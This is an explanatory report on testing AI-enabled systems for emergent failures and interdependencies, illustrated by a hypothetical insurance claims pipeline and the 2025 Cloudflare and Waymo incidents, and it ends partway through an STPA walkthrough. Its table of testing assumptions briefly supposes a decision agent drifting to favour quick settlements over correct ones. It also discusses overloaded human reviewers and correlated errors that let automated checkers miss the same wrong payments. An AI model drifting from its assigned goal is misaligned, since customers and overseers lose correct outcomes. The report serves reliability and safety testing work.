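# Testing complex AI-enabled systems for unanticipated behaviour and interdependencies

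## What are unanticipated behaviour and interdependency in a system that contains AI?

An AI-enabled system is one in which at least one part is a trained model. It includes the software around the model, the data, the companies that supply the parts and the people who operate them. Testing such a system for unanticipated behaviour means looking for things it does that its designers did not plan or expect, especially those caused by its parts affecting one another. Much of the vocabulary for this testing comes from dependable computing, and many of the cautionary cases come from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. There is now more to test because companies connect language models to databases, payment systems, staff and other language models.

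### An example: the claims system

Suppose an insurer automates its household claims with the six components below. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it use tools and keep notes between steps.

| Component | What it does | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Reads the customer's claim and writes a summary | Retrieval tool and decision agent |
| Retrieval tool | Fetches the customer's policy from a database | Decision agent |
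| Decision agent | Accepts or refuses the claim and sets an amount; runs on the same language model as the intake agent | Fraud classifier |
| Fraud classifier | Scores the claim for likely fraud; the insurer retrains it on past decisions | Payment service, or the reviewers if the case is doubtful |
| Human reviewers | Settle doubtful cases, which reach them in one queue | Payment service and the record of past decisions |
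| Payment service | Pays the customer | The customer's bank |

A component is a part that a team can test alone. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats every component as a system, which an engineer can divide again until further division is impossible or of no interest. The reviewers are therefore a component, and so is the language model inside each agent. An interface is the boundary at which one component delivers its output to another. The interface between the two agents is a page of ordinary prose, and a format check won't reject a well-written sentence for being wrong.

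The same authors distinguish between fault, error and failure, which people mix up in everyday speech. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service delivered departs from correct service. An out-of-date policy in the insurer's database is a fault, and it lies dormant until that customer makes a claim. The decision agent then works with a wrong figure, which is an error. The system fails if the customer receives the wrong sum, but not if a reviewer corrects the figure first. Which term applies also depends on where one draws the system boundary. A wrong document from the retrieval tool is a failure of the tool, but only an internal error for the whole system.

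### How the parts affect one another

An interdependency exists when a change in one component alters how another behaves, directly or through something they share. Infrastructure specialists often use the word more narrowly. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) call a one-way influence a dependency and reserve "interdependency" for influence in both directions, and the slides *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* reproduce their definitions. The wider sense suits testing better because a tester seldom knows at the outset whether an influence runs both ways.

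The claims system has three interdependencies that are not obvious from its flow of documents. One is the shared language model. If the model reads 03/04 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April, the intake agent records the wrong date, and the decision agent doesn't notice the error when it rereads the customer's letter, because it uses the same model. Suppose each agent misreads one date in a hundred. Both would misread the same date in one claim in ten thousand if their errors were independent, but in one claim in a hundred if their errors always coincided, and the second reading would then catch none of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a model, a supplier, data or infrastructure.

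The fraud classifier creates a feedback loop, in which a component's output returns to it through other components. The classifier learns from past decisions that its own scores influenced. Feedback is not a defect in itself. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes systems generally as components kept in balance by feedback loops of information and control. But this loop can go wrong without anyone noticing. If reviewers tend to refuse claims with high scores, the refusals enter the training data as examples of fraud, and the next version of the classifier scores similar claims even higher, whether or not any customer lied.

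All doubtful cases wait in one queue for the same reviewers, so trouble in one component can take up attention that cases from another need. A failure that spreads from one component to others is called a cascade. For example, the retrieval tool might start to return incomplete policies, causing the decision agent to mark more claims as doubtful. As the queue grows, the reviewers could hurry and let mistakes through, and the insurer could then retrain the classifier on those mistakes.

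### What "unanticipated" can mean

Whether that cascade would count as unanticipated depends on whose expectations it is judged against. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) divides extreme surprises into three types, which apply equally well to smaller surprises.

An event may be unanticipated because nobody imagined it. For example, the intake agent's summaries might drift towards wording that the classifier has learned to associate with fraud, when no one at the insurer had thought of style as a risk. The team may also have imagined an event but dismissed it as too unlikely to plan for, such as a storm that triples the number of claims in the same week that the supplier updates the language model. Other events surprise the team even though someone else could have predicted them. A clerk who had handled claims for twenty years could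 have told the team that customers who hear nothing for ten days send the same claim again, but nobody asked. In *Concept-of-Operations for Testing AI Systems*, Sherry, Shortle and colleagues list this last kind, the things "we could have known about", among the causes of accidents in which components interact badly.

Aven separates the types because they call for different measures. Interviews will bring out, with little effort, what the clerk knows. If an event was dismissed, someone has to re-examine the estimate that led to its dismissal. To find events nobody has imagined, the team needs a search that does not depend on anyone's list. Haugen and Vinnem (2015) go further and would reserve the label "black swan" for these unimagined events, because they think using it more broadly leads to poor risk management. Their concern is reasonable, because a team that uses the same label for a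 neglected warning and an unforeseeable event gives itself an excuse for the neglect.

### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that arises from interaction and that a tester does not see in any component alone. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses a stricter working definition, under which nobody can deduce or explain the behaviour from the single components. A problem with the stricter definition is that it makes emergence depend on the current state of knowledge. Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, gives the example of traffic jams, which look emergent until someone adds to the model of each driver the rule that a fast car stuck behind slow ones has to brake. He suspects the term is "more glitter than substance" and attributes the misbehaviour to ignorance of what each component can do, how the components interact,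 or what people will turn out to want from the whole.

Rushby also shows how a system can misbehave after engineers have verified it. They might prove that components A and B together guarantee a property P, and that A and C together guarantee a property Q. When all three run, P may still fail because C disrupts the exchange between A and B. In the claims system, A could be the decision agent, B the reviewers and C the fraud classifier. P could be that a reviewer sees every doubtful claim within a day, and Q that every claim gets a score before payment. If the classifier flags too many claims, the review queue fills up and P fails, even though Q still holds. Rushby calls this an unanticipated interaction. He distinguishes it from an unanticipated requirement, which is a property that nobody thought to state, such as that two customers with the same loss should receive the same amount.

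### Why changing one thing at a time misleads

A little algebra shows how interactions of this kind escape a careful tester. Let y be the number of wrong payments per thousand claims. Let x₁ be 1 if the insurer has introduced a new claim form and 0 if it has not, and let x₂ be 1 if the reviewers' queue is full and 0 otherwise. Then

y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

Here a is the number of wrong payments when neither condition holds, b₁ and b₂ are the effects of each condition alone, and b₁₂, the interaction term, is the extra effect when both hold. If a = 4, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 2 and b₁₂ = 30, the new form alone raises wrong payments from 4 to 5, and the full queue alone raises them to 6. A tester who has tried each change separately adds the two effects and expects 7 wrong payments when both conditions hold, but the equation gives 37.

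The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is ordinary. The new form makes the intake agent misread more claims. Reviewers normally catch these errors, but they go unchecked when the queue is full.

Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 changes y by b₁ + b₁₂x₂, so the measured effect of the form depends on the state of the queue during the test. If b₁ and b₂ were both zero, testing one change at a time would reveal no effect, but the two changes together would still be dangerous. A negative b₁₂ can make two harmful changes cancel out. The effects add up when b₁₂ is zero, and otherwise the response is non-linear. Calling it non-linear is a much weaker claim than calling the system chaotic, which in mathematics means that tiny initial differences grow.

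### Perrow: complexity and coupling

Engineers and sociologists were thinking about such combinations long before language models existed. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) restates the two system properties on which the theory rests. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned and unexpected ways, leading to sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that each part is closely linked to many others, so a change in one quickly alters the rest. Perrow held that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented.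 He called such accidents normal and concluded that people should not build such a system if one would be catastrophic.

The claims system is interactively complex because of its shared model and feedback loop. How tightly coupled it is depends on the chosen payment delay, since paying within seconds leaves no time to intervene and holding payment overnight leaves some.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, which means adding spare or backup parts. They accept his criticism of redundancy. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Leveson adds an example from a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, where every software problem in flight testing came from the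 part that managed the redundancy. But Dulac and colleagues argue that designers have other ways to make systems safe. They describe air traffic control as safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors with few, carefully controlled handovers.

A more awkward objection is that nobody has settled how to measure Perrow's two properties. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, quotes Hopkins's earlier criticism of the theory's "ill-defined concepts" and its lack of criteria for measuring them. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the related worry that no record of accident-free years could count against the theory.

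Some researchers have tried to measure the complexity Perrow describes. Sammarco reports that Wolf (2000) built an index of complexity for oil refineries from the number of process units, pipes and connection points, and found more fires, explosions and accidental releases at refineries that were complex and tightly coupled. The index applies only to refineries. Sammarco himself drew the dependencies in the requirements of a computerised lighting system as a graph and computed 15 measures from it, including the number of independent paths. (He uses "linear" to mean that a system has a single path, not in the algebraic sense above.) He then had 32 people operate simulations of a more complex and a less complex version. Five of the 15 measures correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found the system, and all three qualities fell as complexity rose. These results describe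 how operators perceived one small system and provide little evidence about accidents. Perrow's terms are useful for questioning a design, but they do not yet give teams a score for comparing two designs.

### Leveson: accidents in which nothing breaks

Perrow concentrated on failures that combine in unexpected ways. Sherry and colleagues list "no component fails" among the criteria of a normal accident, but that condition is more properly credited to Leveson, who made it central to her account. In one of her examples, a computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When a signal arrived that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls.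 It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle, the reactor overheated and its contents went into the atmosphere.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) discusses the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component did what its specification required. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The software interpreted these signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines too early.

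Whether a component failed here depends partly on the definition of failure. For Leveson, a component fails only when it does not meet its specified requirements. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, so a specification can itself contain a fault, and by their definition the instruction to freeze the controls was such a fault. Under either definition, a test that compares each component with its specification would have passed them all. The claims system has a similar rule. "If in doubt, send the claim to a reviewer" is sensible for each component but hazardous when they all apply it in the same week.

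Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property. An engineer can establish how reliable a valve is by examining it alone, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. Leveson attributes accidents to inadequate control over how the parts interact, and she used this idea to develop a method for analysing designs.

### Model, agent and deployed system

When testing language models, it matters a good deal which level of the system is tested. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish three nested levels that apply well beyond the military. The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model together with its memory, its tools and the software that runs it step by step. The deployed system consists of the agents and human operators within an organisation.

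Each level adds its own difficulties. Developers cannot understand a model's inner workings well enough to predict its behaviour, so they observe its responses to chosen inputs, which never cover every possible input. In an agent, each output becomes the next input, so variation across a chain of answers differs from the variation a tester measured in single answers. An agent with memory may also behave differently a week after testing, even though nobody has changed it.

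Some behaviour of the deployed system appears only when its parts are combined, and investigators struggle to trace it to any one part. Richard and colleagues leave classical machine learning out of their study, but a component such as the fraud classifier also belongs in this system. So do the changes the technology causes in who decides what and who knows what among the people around it. Once the agents settle all the easy claims, the insurer's reviewers see only hard ones and may gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, an effect that testing the decision agent alone could not reveal.

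## Why can a system fail when every part has passed its tests?

In late 2025, two companies published accounts of large failures in systems that contain trained models. In each, one part of the system sent another more than it could handle, and the harm spread from there. Neither failure began with a model giving a wrong answer.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic to many websites and filters out attacks on them. A machine-learning model uses a list of traits, called features, to score how likely each request is to have come from a bot. The software that routes traffic reads this list from a file. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare copies it to every machine in its network so that the model keeps up with new kinds of bot.

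Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change let users see the descriptions of some underlying tables they could already read. The query that generated the feature file retrieved column names without specifying a database, so it began to return duplicates from those tables, and the file more than doubled in size. The routing software normally used about 60 features and set aside memory for at most 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

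The symptoms misled the engineers into suspecting an attack. They were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran, and for a while the whole network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside equipment, also happened to go down at the same time. Customers on an older version of the routing software saw no errors, but every request to their sites received a bot score of zero, so those who had set rules to block bots turned away real visitors.

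Engineers could have found the crash by testing the routing software alone with a file of 201 features. But the limit was more than three times normal use and Cloudflare's own software wrote the file, so an oversized file probably seemed too unlikely to test. A test of the permission change alone would have passed, because users saw the tables they had the right to see. To predict the outage, someone had to know both that the query relied on the old permissions and that the routing software relied on the query. Cloudflare now plans to check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks input from users.

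### The stalled Waymo cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests out of caution early in the service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests came in a "concentrated spike" and a backlog formed.

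According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says that dark traffic lights did not cause all of those stops and that more than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself.

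The cars interacted through the queue for remote workers, and queues fail with little warning. If, for example, the remote workers could answer 20 requests a minute, cars would wait only briefly at 10 requests a minute and not much longer at 15. At 25, the queue would grow by five requests every minute. After an hour, 300 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take 15 minutes to reach the front. Smaller outages, in which demand stayed below capacity, therefore provide almost no evidence of what happens when demand exceeds it.

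Some of the stopped robotaxis then blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to a city hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that city staff rang the hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

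No test of a single car would have revealed this problem. A car that met a dark traffic light on a test track would ask for confirmation, get a prompt answer and drive on correctly. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). A load test of the remote desk could have revealed the problem if the tester had simulated enough requests, but how many were enough depended on the size of the fleet and of the power cut. Similarly, at Cloudflare, a test of one part would have exposed the weakness only if the tester had known what the other parts might send it.

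### Why checked pairs do not make a checked system

The Cloudflare outage fits Rushby's argument, illustrated earlier by the claims system, that proving A and B guarantee P, and A and C guarantee Q, does not ensure P when all three run together. Here A could be the query, B the routing software and C the new permission scheme. P is that every feature file fits within the limit, which held while the query and the routing software ran under the old permissions. Q is that each user sees accurate descriptions of the tables they may read, which the query and the new permissions achieved. With all three in place, P failed. It is debatable whether the routing software behaved correctly when it crashed, but the file was too large either way.

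The first proof does not carry over because it depends on the unstated premise that nothing else changes how A and B affect each other. A successful test of A with B has the same premise. The claims system has six components, so a team that tests all 15 pairs has still not tested any of the 20 groups of three. Rushby cites this problem as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

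Engineers can block some of the unintended ways that parts of a system affect each other. For example, they can stop one program from writing into another's memory or taking all the processor's time. Rushby warns that parts can still affect each other through the physical world, and gives the example of Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks. No diagram of the aircraft's controls would have connected the two, but in 2000 debris from a burst tyre led to the rupture of a tank. Similarly, Waymo's cars ran on separate computers but shared the streets and the remote workers.

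Component tests are also limited because safety goals often have no meaning for the components, an observation Rushby cites from Black and Koopman. An autonomous car should not collide with anything, but the concept of collision doesn't apply to a brake. Black and Koopman suggest giving each component a local goal so that together the goals amount to the system's goal, while allowing for an unknown remainder that the team tries to shrink. Rushby thinks this rests on too simple a view of how goals combine when components interact. The Waymo case supports him, because whether the remote desk could meet its goal of answering every request promptly depended on what hundreds of cars were doing.

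### Chains of steps and pairs of checkers

Reliable components can make an unreliable system even when they don't interact in unexpected ways. Suppose an agent handles a claim in twenty steps, each of which succeeds 99 times in 100. If the errors are independent, all twenty steps succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Every step would pass a test that required a 99% success rate, but about 18 claims in 100 would have at least one failed step. For 99% of claims to succeed, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

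A chain's success rate is close to its lowest when its steps fail independently. If every step fails on the same one claim in a hundred and on no others, the chain succeeds 99% of the time. If no two steps fail on the same claim, it succeeds 80% of the time. Both figures assume that each step fails as rarely in the chain as it did in its own test. That is doubtful when, as Richard and colleagues point out, each output becomes the next input.

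For checkers, correlated errors do harm. Suppose the insurer adds two automated checkers, each of which misses a share p of wrong payments. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, equal to 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second comes from the definition of correlation: when two errors have the same probability p, ρ is the amount by which their joint probability exceeds p², divided by p(1 − p). If each checker misses 5%, independent checkers both miss 0.25% of wrong payments. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 2.6%, more than ten times as many, and neither checker would look any worse in its own test.

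Researchers have measured this correlation for language models, and it is well above zero. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge factual claims and found that their errors on the false claims had an average correlation of 0.25. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models that were current in June 2026 and found 0.46 on a mixture of well-known benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another. If two checkers each have a miss rate of 5%, correlations from 0.25 to 0.46 mean that both miss the same 1.4% to 2.4% of cases. These studies used exam questions and short statements, so an insurer would need to measure its own checkers on its own claims.

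Buying the second checker from a different developer helps only a little. In Chen's mixed set of benchmarks, the correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. The share varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, largely because some models are more accurate than others.

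Models from different companies may also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared models from Google and the company Writer that had no publicly stated connection.

The two models gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which matters when choosing a backup supplier.

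Adding more checkers soon brings little benefit. Kohli uses a standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), to convert k votes with an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some items contained ambiguous sentences, so part of the shared error may be reasonable disagreement with that majority.

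Pairwise measurements also do not determine how often a whole group fails together, for much the same reason that the behaviour of Rushby's pairs does not determine the behaviour of the three. Three checkers might each be wrong half the time, with any two of them erring independently. If all three err independently, they are all wrong in one case in eight. But if either exactly one checker or all three are wrong in every case, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, all three are wrong in one case in four, even though each is still wrong half the time and every pair is still independent.

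Chen proves the general result and shows that the gap occurs in real data. When 67 models attempted the same 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. Seventeen cases are few, and a mistake in the benchmark's answers would look like a shared error, but the result is a good reason to count joint failures directly.

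Counting shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues offer a method that can detect some of them without the answers. They give each checker a claim and its opposite, separately. For the insurer, these could be "the damage happened before the policy began" and "the damage happened on or after the day the policy began". If both checkers accept both claims, one of the claims must be false, so the checkers share an error, and nobody needs to look up the date. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method doesn't detect the error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that the method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers.

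### What established testing takes for granted

Independence is one of several assumptions that testers make, often without writing them down. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions in four groups. This report adds the examples from the claims system.

| Group | What established testing assumes | How the claims system could break it |
|---|---|---|
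| Specifiability | Testers can describe in advance the range of behaviour, the inputs, and the tools and services the system will use | The intake agent opens a link in a customer's letter and reads a page that no tester has seen |
| Stability | Repeated runs come from the same stable process, evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and the goal stays fixed | The decision agent keeps notes on past claims and comes to favour quick settlements over correct ones |
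| Composability | A component behaves inside the system as it did in its test, and its specified interactions explain the behaviour of the whole | The intake agent writes summaries unlike those that testers gave the decision agent |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | Reviewers receive 300 doubtful claims in a morning and approve them unread |

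Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight assumptions. The test results still hold for whatever the team tested, but they become weaker evidence of how the system will behave in use. For the stability assumption, this evidence also weakens with time. The researchers base their argument on a review of practices and research, mostly with military command in mind, and do not measure how often each assumption fails.

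Composability matters most directly when every part of a system has passed its tests. Engineers do integration testing because they have never expected a component to behave exactly the same inside a system as it does alone. But they do expect any differences to be limited and traceable to the integration, and they expect to be able to predict the system's behaviour from its components and the specified connections between them. If both expectations hold, a team can test the components thoroughly and then test the system only for what the connections add.

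Conventional programs connect through a specification fixed at design time, and a tester can check each side against it. When AI agents are connected, one generates text during the run and another interprets it, so the receiving agent gets inputs that its testers did not choose and may never have seen. If the agents share a memory, one misleading entry can also change how all of them behave, and a tester watching any single agent could miss the pattern.

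Besides emergent behaviour, Richard and colleagues describe three ways in which interactions between components complicate testing. Outputs that are valid separately may contradict each other. For example, the retrieval tool could fetch today's policy while the decision agent values the damage as of last month, and the insurer would then apply the wrong terms to a correct valuation. Errors may also be treated as more certain as agents pass them on, so that "possibly storm damage" in a letter becomes "storm damage" in the summary and an established cause in the decision. Finally, the way components are connected can matter as much as the components themselves. The same parts form a different system if the fraud classifier runs before the decision agent instead of after it.

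Models that are each safe alone can give unsafe results together. Xing and Lin (2025) make this point in *Looking Forward* about agents that each behave as intended. Testing the whole system is necessary, but it does not automatically solve the problem. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A team that runs each version of its system once could easily mistake that variation for an improvement.

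*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, gives an everyday case of a connection that fails.

 

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes on an accurate request in plain prose, but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing the prose with a form that has named fields, so that an empty field stops the booking and prompts a question. A form also restores a fixed interface for testers to check. It wouldn't catch every error, because a claim date that the intake agent has misread would still fit the date field.

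### How often failures arise between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classify what goes wrong when several language-model agents work together. They studied traces, the recorded sequences of messages and actions in single runs, from seven popular software frameworks. They read 150 traces closely and listed 14 kinds of failure. Human annotators who applied the list had an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their accompanying dataset now holds more than 1,600 annotated traces.

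The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. Failures of system design include agents ignoring the task's instructions or repeating steps they have already finished. Misalignment between agents covers an agent withholding information, ignoring what another has told it, or proceeding on an ambiguous request without asking. Failures of verification occur when agents stop too early or approve a wrong result. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes shares of 42% for system design, 37% for misalignment and 21% for verification, from an early version of the work with about 200 traces. A later breakdown in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts misalignment at 32%. Withheld information makes up under 1% of failures in that breakdown, and failing to ask for clarification makes up nearly 7%.

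Roughly a third of these failures, then, need at least two agents, so no test of a single agent can produce them. Many of the others could show up in single-agent tests, since an agent that repeats finished steps may well do so alone. The boundary is not sharp, because an agent may ignore its instructions only after another agent has sent it ten pages of text. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to carry several labels because its causes often interact. The paper's data come only from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so they cannot show how often the same communication problems occur in runs that end well. Cemri's shares show how a system's failures divide, but not how often it fails.

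### What component tests still contribute

Component tests are still worth running because they are easy to repeat and catch faults that would otherwise complicate every test of the whole system. They also help with diagnosis. When a claim goes wrong, the team can give each component the exact input it received in that run. If every output is acceptable for its input, the team knows to look at how the components combine.

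Better components also reduce failures that spread. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure. The formula for two checkers also shows the benefit of better components. If each checker misses 5% of wrong payments and the correlation is 0.36, 2.0% get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, the improvement that Gorbett and colleagues found from mixing families, reduces this to 1.5%. Halving each checker's miss rate at the original correlation reduces it to 0.9%, and a team can measure the lower miss rates by testing each checker separately.

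Interaction can also repair errors. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this using Byzantine faults, in which a faulty member of a group may send the others any message, including a false one. A classical result is that a group can reach reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two. The researchers built groups of seven language-model agents, made as many as six of them "faulty", let them exchange answers and measured how many ended up with the correct answer.

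When six agents were faulty and every agent could see every other, the share of correct answers rose after discussion from 27% to 74% on a set of safety questions and from 63% to 81% on mathematics questions. The groups corrected many errors, but the faults were mild. The faulty agents mostly ran on a weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and did not set out to deceive. Even if the one strong agent got every mathematics question right, the faulty agents must have given at least 34 correct answers out of 60 before any discussion. The researchers used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong and weak models differed on them. Their comparison with conventional software agents is also uneven, because the main results compare two faulty conventional agents with six faulty language-model agents.

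The arrangement of the group made a large difference. In a star, all messages pass through one central agent. With the strong agent at the centre and six weak ones around it, correct answers to the safety questions rose from 34% to 94%. With a weak agent at the centre, they rose only from 23% to 34%. The researchers then had agents state their confidence and adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. In the star with a weak centre, this reduced correct answers from 17% to 4%. Reading confidence from the models' internal activity worked better, but still only 29% of the answers in that star were correct, compared with 100% when every agent could see all the others. Both arrangements had the same mix of strong and weak agents, so testing the agents one by one could not have shown which group would recover.

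## How can a team map dependencies before running any test?

Engineers could have found both dependencies behind the Cloudflare outage without running any software. A dependency map is a written record of such connections. A team can draw one up while the design is still easy to change, then use it to choose what to test.

### What belongs on the map

Most software teams already keep a diagram of which program calls which. Such a diagram would have been little help in predicting that Waymo's cars would stall, because the cars did not call one another.

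The map therefore has to include influences that don't pass through a software call. The intake and decision agents run on the same language model, so an update by its supplier changes both on the same day. The reviewers' decisions today become training data that affects the fraud classifier's scores after the next retraining. Someone can change configuration settings, such as the score above which a claim counts as doubtful, without touching a program. Permission changes also affect results. Cloudflare's query returned too much after users gained access, and the retrieval tool would return nothing if its database account lost access. All the components that can send cases to the reviewers share the reviewers' limited attention. Timing matters too, because if the policy database takes in changes overnight, a customer who raises her cover in the morning and claims in the afternoon gets yesterday's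 terms.

The code shows only some of the dependencies. The team also has to read contracts and change logs, and ask people such as the clerk who knew that customers resend a claim after ten days without a reply. The insurer controls every agent in its own pipeline and can inspect them all. If its agents negotiated repairs with a builder's agents, some dependencies would be in the builder's systems, which the insurer might not be able to inspect. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents of different organisations can fall outside any one organisation's controls.

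### Reading a dependency matrix

A dependency matrix is a table that marks where a change in the row's component can alter how the column's component behaves. In the matrix below, O means the row passes its output to the column, M means the column runs on the row's model, T means the row supplies training data, and Q means the row adds to the reviewers' queue.

| A change in this can alter: | Intake agent | Retrieval tool | Decision agent | Fraud classifier | Reviewers | Payment service |
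|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | M | | M | | | |
| Intake agent | | O | O | | | |
| Retrieval tool | | | O | | | |
| Decision agent | | | | O | Q | |
| Fraud classifier | | | | | O, Q | O |
| Reviewers | | | | T | | O |
| Payment service | | | | | | |

Seven of the eleven marked cells contain an O, and a diagram of the document flow would show only those seven. A row with two or more marks also indicates a possible common-cause failure, as the language model's row does for the two agents.

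The cell where the retrieval tool's row meets the payment service's column is empty, so the tool has no direct effect on payments. It can have an indirect effect, because its row has a mark under the decision agent. The decision agent's row has marks under the classifier and the reviewers, and both of their rows have a mark under the payment service. An incomplete policy can therefore affect a payment by two three-step routes.

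In a larger system, a computer can do this by matrix multiplication. Leave out the language model's row so that the table is square, write 1 for a marked cell and 0 for an empty one, and call the result D. The number of two-step routes from component i to component j is

(D²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ DᵢₖDₖⱼ

because each term in the sum is 1 only if i affects k and k affects j. D³ counts three-step routes in the same way, and its entry for the retrieval tool and the payment service is 2. The diagonal of D² reveals loops. The classifier's entry there is 1, for the loop that runs through the reviewers and back into its training data.

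A matrix records that an influence exists, but not how strong it is or when it matters. The table does not show that a new claim form is nearly harmless until the review queue is full.

### The four steps of STPA

A team can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out what harm these connections could do. Leveson developed the method from her account of accidents as failures of control, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

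The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. It must be something the designers can influence: the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. For the insurer, two hazards will do here:

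- H1: the claims system pays money that the customer's policy does not provide for.
- H2: the claims system leaves a valid claim unpaid after the promised date.

A team can invert a hazard to get a constraint, such as "the claims system must pay every valid claim by the promised date". Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the analyst should specify what would be unsafe.

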